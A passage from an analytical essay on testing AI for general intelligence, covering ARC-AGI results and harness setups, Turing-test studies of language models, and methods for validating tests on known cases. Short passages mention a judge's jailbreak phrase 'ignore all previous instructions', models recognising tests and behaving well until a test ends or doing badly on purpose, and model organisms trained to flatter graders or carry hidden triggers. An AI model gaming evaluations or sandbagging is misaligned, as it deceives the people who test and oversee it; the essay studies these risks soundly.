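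Most people would fail some of Armstrong's surprise tests, a drawback he accepts. A commenter asked how a mute person picked at random from the street would manage if the judge suddenly insisted on voice software. Armstrong conceded that his criteria were unfair to the machine, and said he could think of no method with both few false positives and a high hit rate. This unfairness, like the alleged chauvinism of Turing's game, matters much more when interpreting a failure than when deciding whether to trust a pass.

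### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is the main attempt to build a test from unfamiliar problems. In its first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, perhaps by filling in every closed shape or by extending each line until it hits a wall. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. At each step, the player receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a set of permitted actions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

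People can solve the puzzles without training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition, says that two people who tried the hidden tasks of the first version scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two of them solved it. Machine scores were much lower. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that they stayed below 20% on the first version for five years, until 2024. The designers made each later version to address weaknesses that had appeared in the one before.

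Progress has been very fast since then. The November figures below come from ARC Prize's *Results* and, for the standard setup, Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
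| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.51%. In the July row, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on a test of unfamiliar puzzles but did very poorly on a test of unfamiliar games. The poor result on games counts against treating the puzzle score as evidence that the model could cope with novelty in general, though the setup turned out to explain part of the gap.

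Much narrower systems than these have solved some of the puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won an award from ARC Prize, is a network with about 7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network, which searches for short rules that fit the examples. It solved 13.33% of the published ARC-AGI-2 tasks, about as well as the top three competition entries had done on hidden tasks in 2025. In the 2026 competition, a network with 76 million parameters reached 35.69%. None of these systems could hold a conversation, so they are reasonable modern counterparts of the Perl program. They show that a narrow system can get a middling score on ARC, though none of them came close to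 95%.

The competition entries that did come close relied on general-purpose models and a great deal of added engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that used an open language model and scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, several copies of the model write and test programs, and another revises their answers. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, each copy keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices working together. Such an entry draws on more general ability than a small puzzle network does, but its maker designed it for this test. By Armstrong's reasoning, its score is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than the same score from an off-the-shelf model.

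### What the two setups measure

GPT-6.2 scored 30 points higher with one setup than with the other, and the gap was even larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with one and 49.8% with the other. The setups differ mainly in memory. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the earlier part of a long session.

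OpenAI had complained about an earlier version in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest part of this record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, the model's score on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

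Better memory doesn't tell a model the rules of a game it has never seen, so the adapted setup is not an obvious source of false positives. The standard setup, however, may well produce false negatives. The people who supplied the human baseline kept their ordinary memories, and many would have done badly if they had forgotten their reasoning after every move. Astra's scores also suggest that the standard setup measures something besides reasoning. In ARC Prize's tests with that setup, the model scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% at low reasoning effort. Perhaps it writes fuller notes when it can't reason privately. With the adapted setup, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes this as a sign that the software mattered more than reasoning effort.

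Other software adds more than memory. Zeng and colleagues built a system called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. Schema scored about 99% on the published games with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without changing their parameters. Strands Agents, which makes software of this kind, reported 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. The model still has to discover each game's rules, which is most of the difficulty. But Schema's designers, who had seen what the games were like, gave it a good method for discovering them, so they deserve some of the credit for the score.

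It therefore helps to ask whether people use the same setup for unrelated work. OpenAI uses its two memory settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so it is reasonable to count them as part of the system people call GPT-6.2. A procedure for working out the rules of grid games is more like the routines in the Perl program. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to pass with the standard setup too. That seems a fair requirement for robustness, but failing it is weak evidence against general intelligence, because people might also fail it.

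Only scores from the same setup are comparable. TNW admits that many news outlets, itself included, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from a different setup. With the standard setup, the score rose from GPT-5.6's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% in two months, which is still remarkable.

### Does resistance to preparation make a pass worth more?

A pass on ARC-AGI-3 should count for more than a pass on an IQ test, because ARC-AGI-3's designers blocked several ways for a narrow system to pass. Hiding the games rules out memorised solutions, and scoring by the number of actions rules out trying everything until something works. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people even in the games they solved, but Astra usually needed fewer. It also wrote itself notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Notes like these are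 hard to explain if the model was recalling a solution. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed by them, although he thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, which nobody knows.

Still, hiding the questions is only half of Armstrong's remedy, and ARC Prize writes new questions but keeps the same format. It showed an early version of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025 and lets anyone play 25 of the games, so developers know the format and can make thousands of similar games to train on. Competition gives them a strong incentive to do so. In 2026 the two ARC competitions attracted 8,466 teams and nearly 100,000 entries. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, acknowledges that even carefully made puzzle sets became open to overfitting as developers gathered training data aimed at them.

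A model receives each ARC puzzle as a grid of numbers that stand for colours. ARC Prize (2025) reported that a model had used the right colours in its reasoning although nobody had told it what each number stood for. Its training data must have included ARC material, so the format was already familiar, but this doesn't show that it had seen the hidden answers.

Using the colour code is a mild case of recognising a test. Language models' training data includes a great deal about how people evaluate them, and test questions are often tidier than ordinary requests and have a single checkable answer. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected an emissions test. The danger is greatest for tests of good conduct, because a model can behave well until the test ends. It is smaller for tests of ability, because recognising a test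 doesn't enable a model to solve a problem it otherwise couldn't. But recognition may help the model recall text about that particular test, which would inflate its score, and a model could also do badly on purpose. The best precaution is to make the test look like ordinary work.

The clearest evidence comes from a test format that appeared after the model was finished. In a small example mentioned by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. Nobody had built the model for that game, so its position was somewhat like that of Armstrong's rat tracker, although the web is full of advice on the original *Slay the Spire*.

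ARC-AGI-4 will offer a better opportunity. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas, not just applying known ones. If testers run an unchanged GPT-6.2 on it, with its usual memory and no special software, preparation can't explain a high score. A low score would be harder to interpret, because ARC Prize designs each version to capture the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI by looking for tasks that people can do and machines can't yet. As with CAPTCHAs, one can object that if a test was chosen because machines fail it, their failure may reveal little about their intelligence.

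## What Turing tests of language models have measured

Judges in a Turing test make up their questions as they go, so the test doesn't need new tasks every year. What they ask and how they decide determine what the test measures. Researchers have run the test, or something like it, with more than two thousand judges, and some have recorded the judges' reasons as well as their verdicts.

### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

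ELIZA, a program from 1966, picked out keywords in what a person typed and followed simple rules to turn the sentence into a reply. In its best-known role it played a psychotherapist, who can keep asking questions without seeming to know much. PARRY, from 1972, played a paranoid patient. Physicians who read transcripts found it hard to tell whether the patient was a person or the program. Both roles excused replies that would otherwise have seemed odd.

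Contest rules could also help the machines. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) recounts that judges in the early Loebner Prize contests could discuss only one topic, which the hidden player chose. The organisers later required a machine to have a body and senses to win the top prize, partly because some chatbots were getting better at the game without showing any ability to think.

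In 2014 Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that claimed to be a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, fooled 33% of the judges at a contest organised by the University of Reading. The organisers announced that it had passed, because they treated Turing's forecast that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time as a pass mark. But judges who are right two times out of three can tell the chatbot from a human fairly often. The persona probably helped a lot, because a boy writing in his second language can miss the point of a question, or know nothing about a subject, without making anyone suspicious.

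### Jones and Bergen's three-player test

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known Turing tests of language models. In their 2024 paper *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, each judge talked to one hidden player for five minutes. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. Judges in this format can call every player human, and they have no person to compare the machine with.

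In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges talk to a person and a machine at once and decide which was the person. They released the results in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published them in May 2026. The participants were 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden human. The judge saw both conversations on a split screen and had up to five minutes. The software delayed the machine's replies so that their speed wouldn't give it away. The median length of the 1,023 games was only eight messages.

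Jones and Bergen gave every language model a basic prompt containing instructions to convince the judge in a Turing test that it was human, along with some recent news and details of the experiment. In some games they also gave GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 a persona, that of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had tried five prompts on seven models beforehand and chosen the combinations that worked best. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. Picking at random would give 50%.

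| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges do not identify the person significantly more often than chance. A machine can easily meet this criterion if the trial is small enough. On Prolific, GPT-4.5 without the persona passed although judges took it for the human in only 42% of its games, because 76 games were too few to rule out a true figure of 50%. Its 73% with the persona is much stronger evidence, because judges in both groups chose it over the real person significantly more often than chance.

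To give judges more than five minutes, Jones and Bergen later ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new people from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa-3.1 in 56% of its games and ELIZA in 17%. The judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the five-minute games but still couldn't identify the language models.

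### What the judges asked

Turing imagined a judge who asked for a sonnet, a sum and the solution to a chess problem, but the judges in the five-minute games tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of them. They made small talk about things like the player's day or job in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19%, they asked the players outright whether they were human.

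The judges who did best typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model disregard its instructions ("ignore all previous instructions"). Few judges tried either, and Jones and Bergen caution that those who did may simply have been more skilful. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. A model can easily describe being in love, for example, because its training text contains many such descriptions.

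Judges mostly explained their verdicts by the players' manner. The largest group of reasons, 27%, concerned style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase, and 23% concerned how the conversation flowed. Some judges could only say that one player felt right. The most reliable reasons concerned whether a player dealt with questions directly and what the player didn't know. One judge correctly picked a player as human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know."

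People who knew about language models or often used chatbots were no better as judges. The undergraduates were generally better than the Prolific group, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about the campus or the latest slang. They also asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they did better with nearly every kind of question, so it's hard to attribute their advantage to the questions themselves.

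### Why judges still chose ELIZA

Judges mistook ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, for the human in nearly a quarter of its games against real people. If all of these mistakes had come from guessing, judges would have been guessing in about 46% of the games, since a guess is right half the time. But some judges chose ELIZA because they expected an AI to be helpful and polite, and it was neither. One explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

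A single verdict in these games is therefore weak evidence, but a pass over many games is stronger. A machine with ELIZA's 23% chance of fooling each judge would win at least half of twenty independent games less than 1% of the time, and at least half of a hundred almost never. Careless guessing pulls any machine's score towards 50%, so it may have helped LLaMa-3.1 reach 45% with the undergraduates, but it can't explain why judges picked GPT-4.5 over a person as the human 73% of the time. Something about GPT-4.5's messages must have seemed more human to them than the messages real people wrote.

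### A test closer to Turing's instructions

Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They argued that no earlier experiment had followed Turing's paper faithfully, and changed several things in their own.

- They set no time limit. Games against the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, and only 4 of the study's 74 games ended within five.
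- They brought participants to the university, where the judge and the hidden players sat in separate rooms.
- They also ran the game with which Turing began, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and used its result as the standard for the machine.
- They kept computer science and philosophy students out of the games against the machine, because Turing said in 1952 that a judge "should not be expert" about machines.

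The machine, GPT-4-Turbo, failed badly by Turing's own standard. Judges identified it correctly in 36 of 37 games (97%), whereas they were right in 43% of the 37 games between a man and a woman.

Temtsin and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Jones and Bergen's earlier ones to the time limit, but the model and the prompt probably matter more. In their own data, longer games didn't produce more accurate verdicts, and GPT-5 later passed a fifteen-minute test, slightly longer than their average game against the machine. Their model, GPT-4-Turbo, was older than Jones and Bergen's GPT-4.5, and it was prompted to use formal language in replies of up to two sentences, nearly the opposite of Jones and Bergen's slangy persona. The prompt also included an instruction to wait before answering, which a language model can't do by itself. If the chat software didn't add the delay,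 the speed of the replies would have exposed the model.

Their comparison game is still useful. The men fooled the judges in 57% of games, which isn't significantly different from chance, so 50% seems a fair pass mark. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both did better than the men, although against different judges.

### Reading answers and asking questions

The largest study so far, *Turing-like tests for language and vision* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), covered conversation and five other tasks. It collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. Its preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans* (2025), describes the tasks. The three language tasks were writing captions for images, giving the first word that a cue brings to mind, and conversation. The three vision tasks were naming an image's main colour, listing objects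 in it, and moving one's gaze around it.

In most of these tests the judge saw one finished answer or transcript, without questioning anyone, and said whether a person or a machine had produced it. Zhang and colleagues average the judges' accuracy on human answers and their accuracy on machine answers. A perfect imitator would score 0.5, and one that never fooled anybody would score 1. Across the AI systems, the average was 0.57 for captions, 0.53 for word association and 0.57 for conversation, so judges did only slightly better than chance.

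Their live version, in which the judge chose the questions and compared a person with a machine, had quite different results. Judges identified GPT-3.5-Turbo every time, even when the human player tried to sound like a machine. The model sometimes revealed that it was a machine by refusing a question on the grounds that it was an AI program. Such a refusal is poor evidence against intelligence, because it results from the developer's training rather than from an inability to answer. With a LLaMa model whose safeguards the researchers had disabled, judges made some mistakes, though fewer as the conversation went on.

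The gap between these two formats supports Dennett's emphasis on free and determined questioning. It is also a reason not to treat the headline figures as results of Turing's game, because a transcript can seem perfectly human when nobody in the conversation was trying to expose a machine.

The word-association task resembles French's proposal to expose machines by testing unconscious associations. People judging one answer at a time could hardly tell machine answers from human ones, but a simple statistical classifier trained on labelled answers did far better. It also beat people on captions, recognising 83% of the machine-written ones, compared with 46% for people. These results suggest that French was right to rely on statistics, which can reveal differences that an individual judge misses, but they don't show that those differences have much to do with intelligence.

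### Does the game now measure humanlikeness?

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, Benjamin Bergen says the Turing test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness." He says success no longer depends on raw brainpower, because AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people.

The effect of the persona is the best evidence that the test did not rank systems by general intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with or without the persona, yet its score rose from 36% to 73% when the prompt described a character to play. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, although it could write programs and explain physics and ELIZA could do neither.

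Weakness can even be an advantage, because a player who answers a hard question instantly and correctly now looks less human. A capable machine therefore has to hide some of its ability. Turing expected a little of this, since the hidden player in his sample conversation pauses for about thirty seconds over a sum and then gets it wrong. But when he wrote, doing well at chess or poetry seemed the hard part of the imitation. Typos, length and the use of "I" also influenced guesses in Google DeepMind's *A moral Turing test*, where participants tried to tell whether a person or a language model had written the justification for a choice.

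Zhang and colleagues also found little relation between how well a model imitated people and how it scored on standard benchmarks. Judges took conversations between two copies of Blenderbot, an older Facebook chatbot, for human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for conversations between two people. ChatGPT-3.5 was a slightly worse imitator than Blenderbot. Such results are a good reason to measure a system's capability by something other than imitation. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI centre at Cambridge University, Umang Bhatt and his co-authors similarly argued in *Science* in August that researchers should stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a person.

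One can object that playing a part well itself takes general ability. ELIZA couldn't follow a persona prompt. A language model has to work out from a short description how such a person would answer unanticipated questions, and what that person wouldn't know. Jones and Bergen add that the machine must seem more human than about half of the people it is compared with, so they doubt that simple tricks could be enough. This last argument seems too strong, because a judge who goes only by style can pick a machine that has learned to write casually over a person who writes stiffly.

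The 2024 test gives some idea of how much ability a model needs to pass as human, because it gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same prompt. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and GPT-3.5 50%, although GPT-4 was much stronger at most other tasks. They called ELIZA, which follows keyword rules, human 22% of the time. This suggests that passing takes more than keyword rules, but GPT-3.5 apparently had nearly all the ability needed for five minutes of casual chat.

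Working out how to seem human may be a better test of ability than following instructions on how to do it. Even without the persona, the prompt told GPT-4.5 that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human. A shrewd player might have realised that it should write casually and not know too much, but GPT-4.5 mostly didn't. UC San Diego quotes Bergen as saying that models may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". Jones and Bergen reply that every machine needs some instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That is true, but they found the winning persona by trial and error, so they deserve part of the credit for the 73%. As Armstrong argued, passing a test is weaker evidence if the machine was prepared for it.

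Bergen's description fits the tests that researchers have run, in which most judges chatted for a few minutes and decided by the players' manner. It needn't fit every Turing test, because a judge may ask about anything. Longer tests with expert judges remain rare. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who were better than other people at recognising machine answers, but they judged finished answers. Jones and Bergen suggest games of an hour or more, judges with expertise in AI or psychology, rewards for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback. An hour would give a judge time to invent a card game, teach it to both players and see how well they play. The judge might identify a machine because it learned too fast, but would still have found out something about its intelligence.

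## Checking a test against cases where the answer is known

Nobody knows the false positive rate of a one-hour test by an expert judge, however demanding it sounds. The direct way to find out is to try the test on known cases, meaning systems or people on whom everyone already agrees. The tester chooses some that have general intelligence and some that don't, writes down the right verdicts, runs the test and counts the mistakes. If there are few, the tester can move on to disputed systems. The tester has to choose the cases and write down the verdicts before seeing any scores, because someone who picks the cases afterwards can make almost any test look good.

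### Two trials on simple agents

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned Legg and Hutter's formula into a test that a computer can run. They made each environment by adding random bits until they formed a complete program in BF, a programming language with eight commands. Each extra bit halves the chance of getting a particular program, so short programs come up more often and the sampling itself applies the formula's weights. On every turn, the agent chooses an action, the program runs, and the first two numbers the program writes are the agent's reward and next observation. Legg and Veness ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

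They tried the test on six agents whose design they knew.

| Agent | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action that has paid best on average, ignoring what it observes |
| Q(0) | Learns what each action is worth in each situation |
| Q(λ) | Also gives credit to earlier actions that led to a reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Also adjusts its own learning rate |
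| MC-AIXI | Builds a model of the environment and simulates possible futures |

Each agent is more sophisticated than the one above it, so the scores should rise down the table, and they did in trials of 100,000 turns. MC-AIXI's score also rose as Legg and Veness let it simulate more futures before each move, another case where they knew in advance that the score should rise.

MC-AIXI ranked lower in shorter trials, apparently because its complex model takes a long time to learn. Legg and Veness treat this as a fact about the agent. But Chollet's definition of intelligence counts how much experience a learner needs, so by that definition the lower ranking might be correct. Even for agents this simple, people have to agree on what intelligence means before they can say which ranking is correct.

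Legg and Veness accept that no experiment can prove an intelligence test correct. Their results could depend on their choice of programming language, BF, though it was the first they tried and small changes to it made little difference. A bigger limitation is that all six agents lack general intelligence. The trial showed that the test can rank simple learners, but not where on the scale general intelligence begins.

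*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) compared people with Q-learning, the basic algorithm behind three of Legg and Veness's agents. It used a simplified version of a different test based on the same theory. The player moves between a few linked squares, which two characters called Good and Evil also visit. Good leaves rewards, Evil leaves penalties, and both repeat a fixed pattern of moves. The player has to work out which is which and where Good will go next. The seven exercises had three to nine squares and 350 moves in all. Twenty staff and PhD students from a university department took the test on a screen with coloured squares and neutral symbols.

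On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference well within chance.

It is much more reasonable to give up the test than to conclude that university staff are no more intelligent than Q-learning. The evidence that people have far more general ability is overwhelming, while the evidence for the test was a theory and several simplifications. The staff could read the instructions, for example, but Q-learning could not, and the researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings to find the one that suited it best. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave up the test. They suspect that its environments were too simple to allow rich interaction or building on earlier knowledge. Legg and Veness add that patterns with a simple random structure suit algorithms better than they suit people.

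The test had looked sound within each group, because both people and Q-learning scored lower when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, as they should. A researcher who had tested only people, or only algorithms, might have called it valid. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude that a test can work for humans and machines separately and still fail to place them on one scale. Legg and Veness tested no people, so their test hasn't been checked this way.

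Rejecting a test because a machine did well on it avoids the experimenters' regress if everyone agrees that the machine isn't generally intelligent. Everyone agrees about Q-learning, but Astra's general intelligence is disputed, so a sceptic can't use Astra's high scores in the same way to discredit a test.

Designers also risk fitting the test to the known cases. If they revise a test until people beat Q-learning, that result is no longer evidence that the test works, and they need new cases to check it. The same applies to ARC-AGI, whose designers choose tasks that current machines fail.

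### Clear cases and doubtful ones

Doctors have often found that tests that did well on clear cases did badly in ordinary use. In 1978 the medical researchers Ransohoff and Feinstein explained that this happened because studies of new tests had included too narrow a range of ill and healthy people, a problem now called spectrum bias.

One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance that some tumours release. In *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975) tried the test on 956 elderly Australians who had not been selected for illness. The test was positive for 44 of them, but doctors found cancer in only 8 of those 44 over the next four years. Another 18 people developed cancer after a negative result.

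Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain how this happens. Most illnesses vary in severity, and doctors set a cutoff for diagnosis. Measurement errors matter most for people near the cutoff, because even a small error can misclassify them. A study that compares the very ill with the very healthy leaves these people out. Few tests respond to only one illness, so false positives tend to come from conditions that resemble the one being tested for.

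In their invented example, a test for bacterial infection has a hit rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 3% when researchers compare patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic one. In the general population the figures are 72% and 8%. If one patient in ten has an infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time under the first pair of figures but only half the time under the second.

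Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*. They ran several COVID-19 antibody tests on blood from 856 residents of a German district, using a slower laboratory test as the standard. Then they dropped the 241 samples on which the standard gave a middling result. Hit rates rose by nearly ten percentage points for one test and by about nine, seven and two for three others. The higher rates were close to those the manufacturers had published. False positive rates changed much less, so a narrow choice of cases can distort one rate more than the other.

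For intelligence tests, the clear cases are typical adults, who have general intelligence, and programs like ELIZA, which don't. Language models are the doubtful cases, and they are harder to deal with than a borderline blood sample, which contains a modest amount of the same antibodies as a clearly positive one. A language model may know far more than any adult and still be worse at learning a new job, so it doesn't simply fall between an adult and ELIZA on a single scale. Broad knowledge is a good candidate for the condition that resembles the target, since it helps with nearly every test but is not the ability to learn.

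Collecting many clear cases doesn't solve this. Suppose a tester tries 300 simple programs and all of them fail. If the false positive rate were 1%, the chance of all 300 failing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But this holds only for systems like the ones tested. If they were all small programs with hand-written rules, the result gives almost no information about language models. Testing 300 slightly different copies of one language model wouldn't be much better, because they would probably all pass or all fail for the same reason.

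Older language models are known cases that more closely resemble current models. People have learned their weaknesses through years of use, so it is easier to agree now than in 2022 about whether GPT-3.5 had general intelligence. Judges in Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment called GPT-3.5 human half the time. Anyone who accepts that it lacked general intelligence should conclude that a five-minute chat has a high false positive rate for language models, which could not be inferred from the ELIZA result alone. However, this evidence becomes less relevant as developers build new kinds of model.

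### Making known cases to order

Researchers can also train a model for which they know the correct test result in advance. AI safety researchers call such models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) presents a method for identifying whose approval a model is trying to win, for example that of whoever grades its answers. Nobody knows the right answer for a new model, so the researchers trained several models, each to flatter a different authority, and checked whether the method picked the right authority each time. If it pointed to the grader for every model, the method would probably be faulty.

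*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) uses an easier version, with instructions instead of training. Five copies of one Claude model received different prompts, written so that the researchers knew how a sound scoring scheme should rank the copies. The researchers wanted this check because AI judges produced the scores, and judges with a shared bias can agree without measuring anything of interest.

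Both studies planted a behavior. Planting an ability is harder, and nobody can plant general intelligence on demand. But testers could create useful cases where general intelligence is known to be absent. They could take a model that fails a test, train it on the answers or on thousands of similar questions, and see whether it then passes. Since they would know exactly what they had added, they would know that a pass came from narrow training and was a false positive. Repeating this with several models and several kinds of training would give a rough false positive rate for systems much more like the disputed ones than ELIZA is.

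The training may change more than the researchers intend. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model with planted behaviour must show that behaviour reliably and remain about as capable as the original model. Otherwise, results from it reveal little about capable, unaltered models. Researchers have often checked only the first condition. *Sleeper Agents*, a well-known 2024 study of models with hidden triggers, did not report whether its models had kept their general ability to chat. The second condition matters even more in a test of intelligence. If the extra training damaged a model's other abilities, the model might fail the test for that reason, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the test was good at spotting prepared models.

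### A signal in a sealed envelope

The gravitational-wave physicists who tested themselves with planted signals also hid their known cases from the people analysing the data. At the LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy, a few colleagues could add none, one or several fake signals to the data, and recorded what they had done in a sealed envelope.

On 16 September 2010, colleagues of the analysts who search for gravitational waves created a fake signal by moving the detectors' mirrors, as *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) explains. It looked like two dead stars or black holes spiralling into each other. The analysts, who didn't know it was fake, estimated that noise would produce such a signal about once in 7,000 years, according to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's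 search for gravitational waves*. They wrote a paper announcing the first direct detection of gravitational waves and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough, before learning in March 2011 that the signal was fake.

The analysts had found the signal but had got its direction and one of its two objects wrong, because the software that produced the fake used an outdated model and contained a sign error. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that in an earlier, less successful exercise, one planted signal arrived during strong ground vibrations, and a rule for discarding bad data removed it from the main list of events. The organisers revealed the answer before anyone had checked the discarded periods.

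These exercises tested the whole procedure, including data rules and software that a theorist might overlook. Benchmark testers could copy the idea by having an outsider secretly enter a person among the models. The person would play the ARC-AGI-3 games through the standard setup, with only the text and notes that a model receives. If a capable person did badly, the setup would be producing false negatives. The outsider could also enter a model trained on leaked answers, to see whether anyone noticed.

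Planted signals mainly show what a procedure misses. To work out how often noise alone would be mistaken for a signal, the physicists also needed a large amount of data containing only noise, and intelligence testers have no comparable data.

### Working outwards from agreed cases

Consciousness researchers have an even worse shortage of known cases. Nearly everyone agrees that healthy, awake adults are conscious, but people agree much less about newborns, octopuses or AI systems. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024), in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, propose extending tests in steps from the agreed cases to the disputed ones.

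Researchers start with adults who can report their experiences and look for tests whose results agree with those reports and with one another. They then apply the tests to a neighbouring group, such as people under sedation or with severe brain injuries, perhaps adding a new test that suits that group. They gain confidence in tests that continue to agree and lose some in those that don't. They also revise their view of how well each test worked on the original group before moving on to more distant groups. Bayne and colleagues compare this with the history of the thermometer, which was first based on people's sense of hot and cold and later used to correct it.

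Moving gradually matters because a test's false positive rate depends on who takes it. In one test, researchers ask patients who can't move or speak to imagine playing tennis, and check whether their brain activity matches that of healthy people. Following the instruction is good evidence that a patient is conscious, but it would be poor evidence that an AI system is, because developers build AI systems to follow instructions.

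If someone passes one test and fails another, Bayne and colleagues suggest asking which result is more likely to be wrong, given how each test has performed on this group and its neighbours. They admit that this is hard to quantify, and it is also unclear which groups count as neighbours. Newborns are closer in ancestry to human adults than octopuses are, but adult octopuses might be closer in some mental abilities. In their reply, *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch raise the question of where to start.

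Intelligence testers could take the same approach, with children, people from many cultures and other apes as the early steps. But none of these steps leads towards language models, which, unlike children and chimpanzees, learn from much of the text on the internet. Older language models are closer to the disputed systems, but researchers would have to judge them by how they had performed in use, without an agreed human standard nearby. A test that worked well on both the older models and the humans and apes might still fail on the disputed systems in the gap between them.

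### Estimating error rates with no known cases

Researchers can sometimes estimate a test's error rates without knowing the right answer for any case. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to do this with two tests and two populations.

Suppose a share θ of some population has the quality in question. Tests 1 and 2 have hit rates h₁ and h₂ and false positive rates f₁ and f₂. If the tests make their errors independently, the four possible results should occur with these frequencies:

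- Passes both: θh₁h₂ + (1 − θ)f₁f₂
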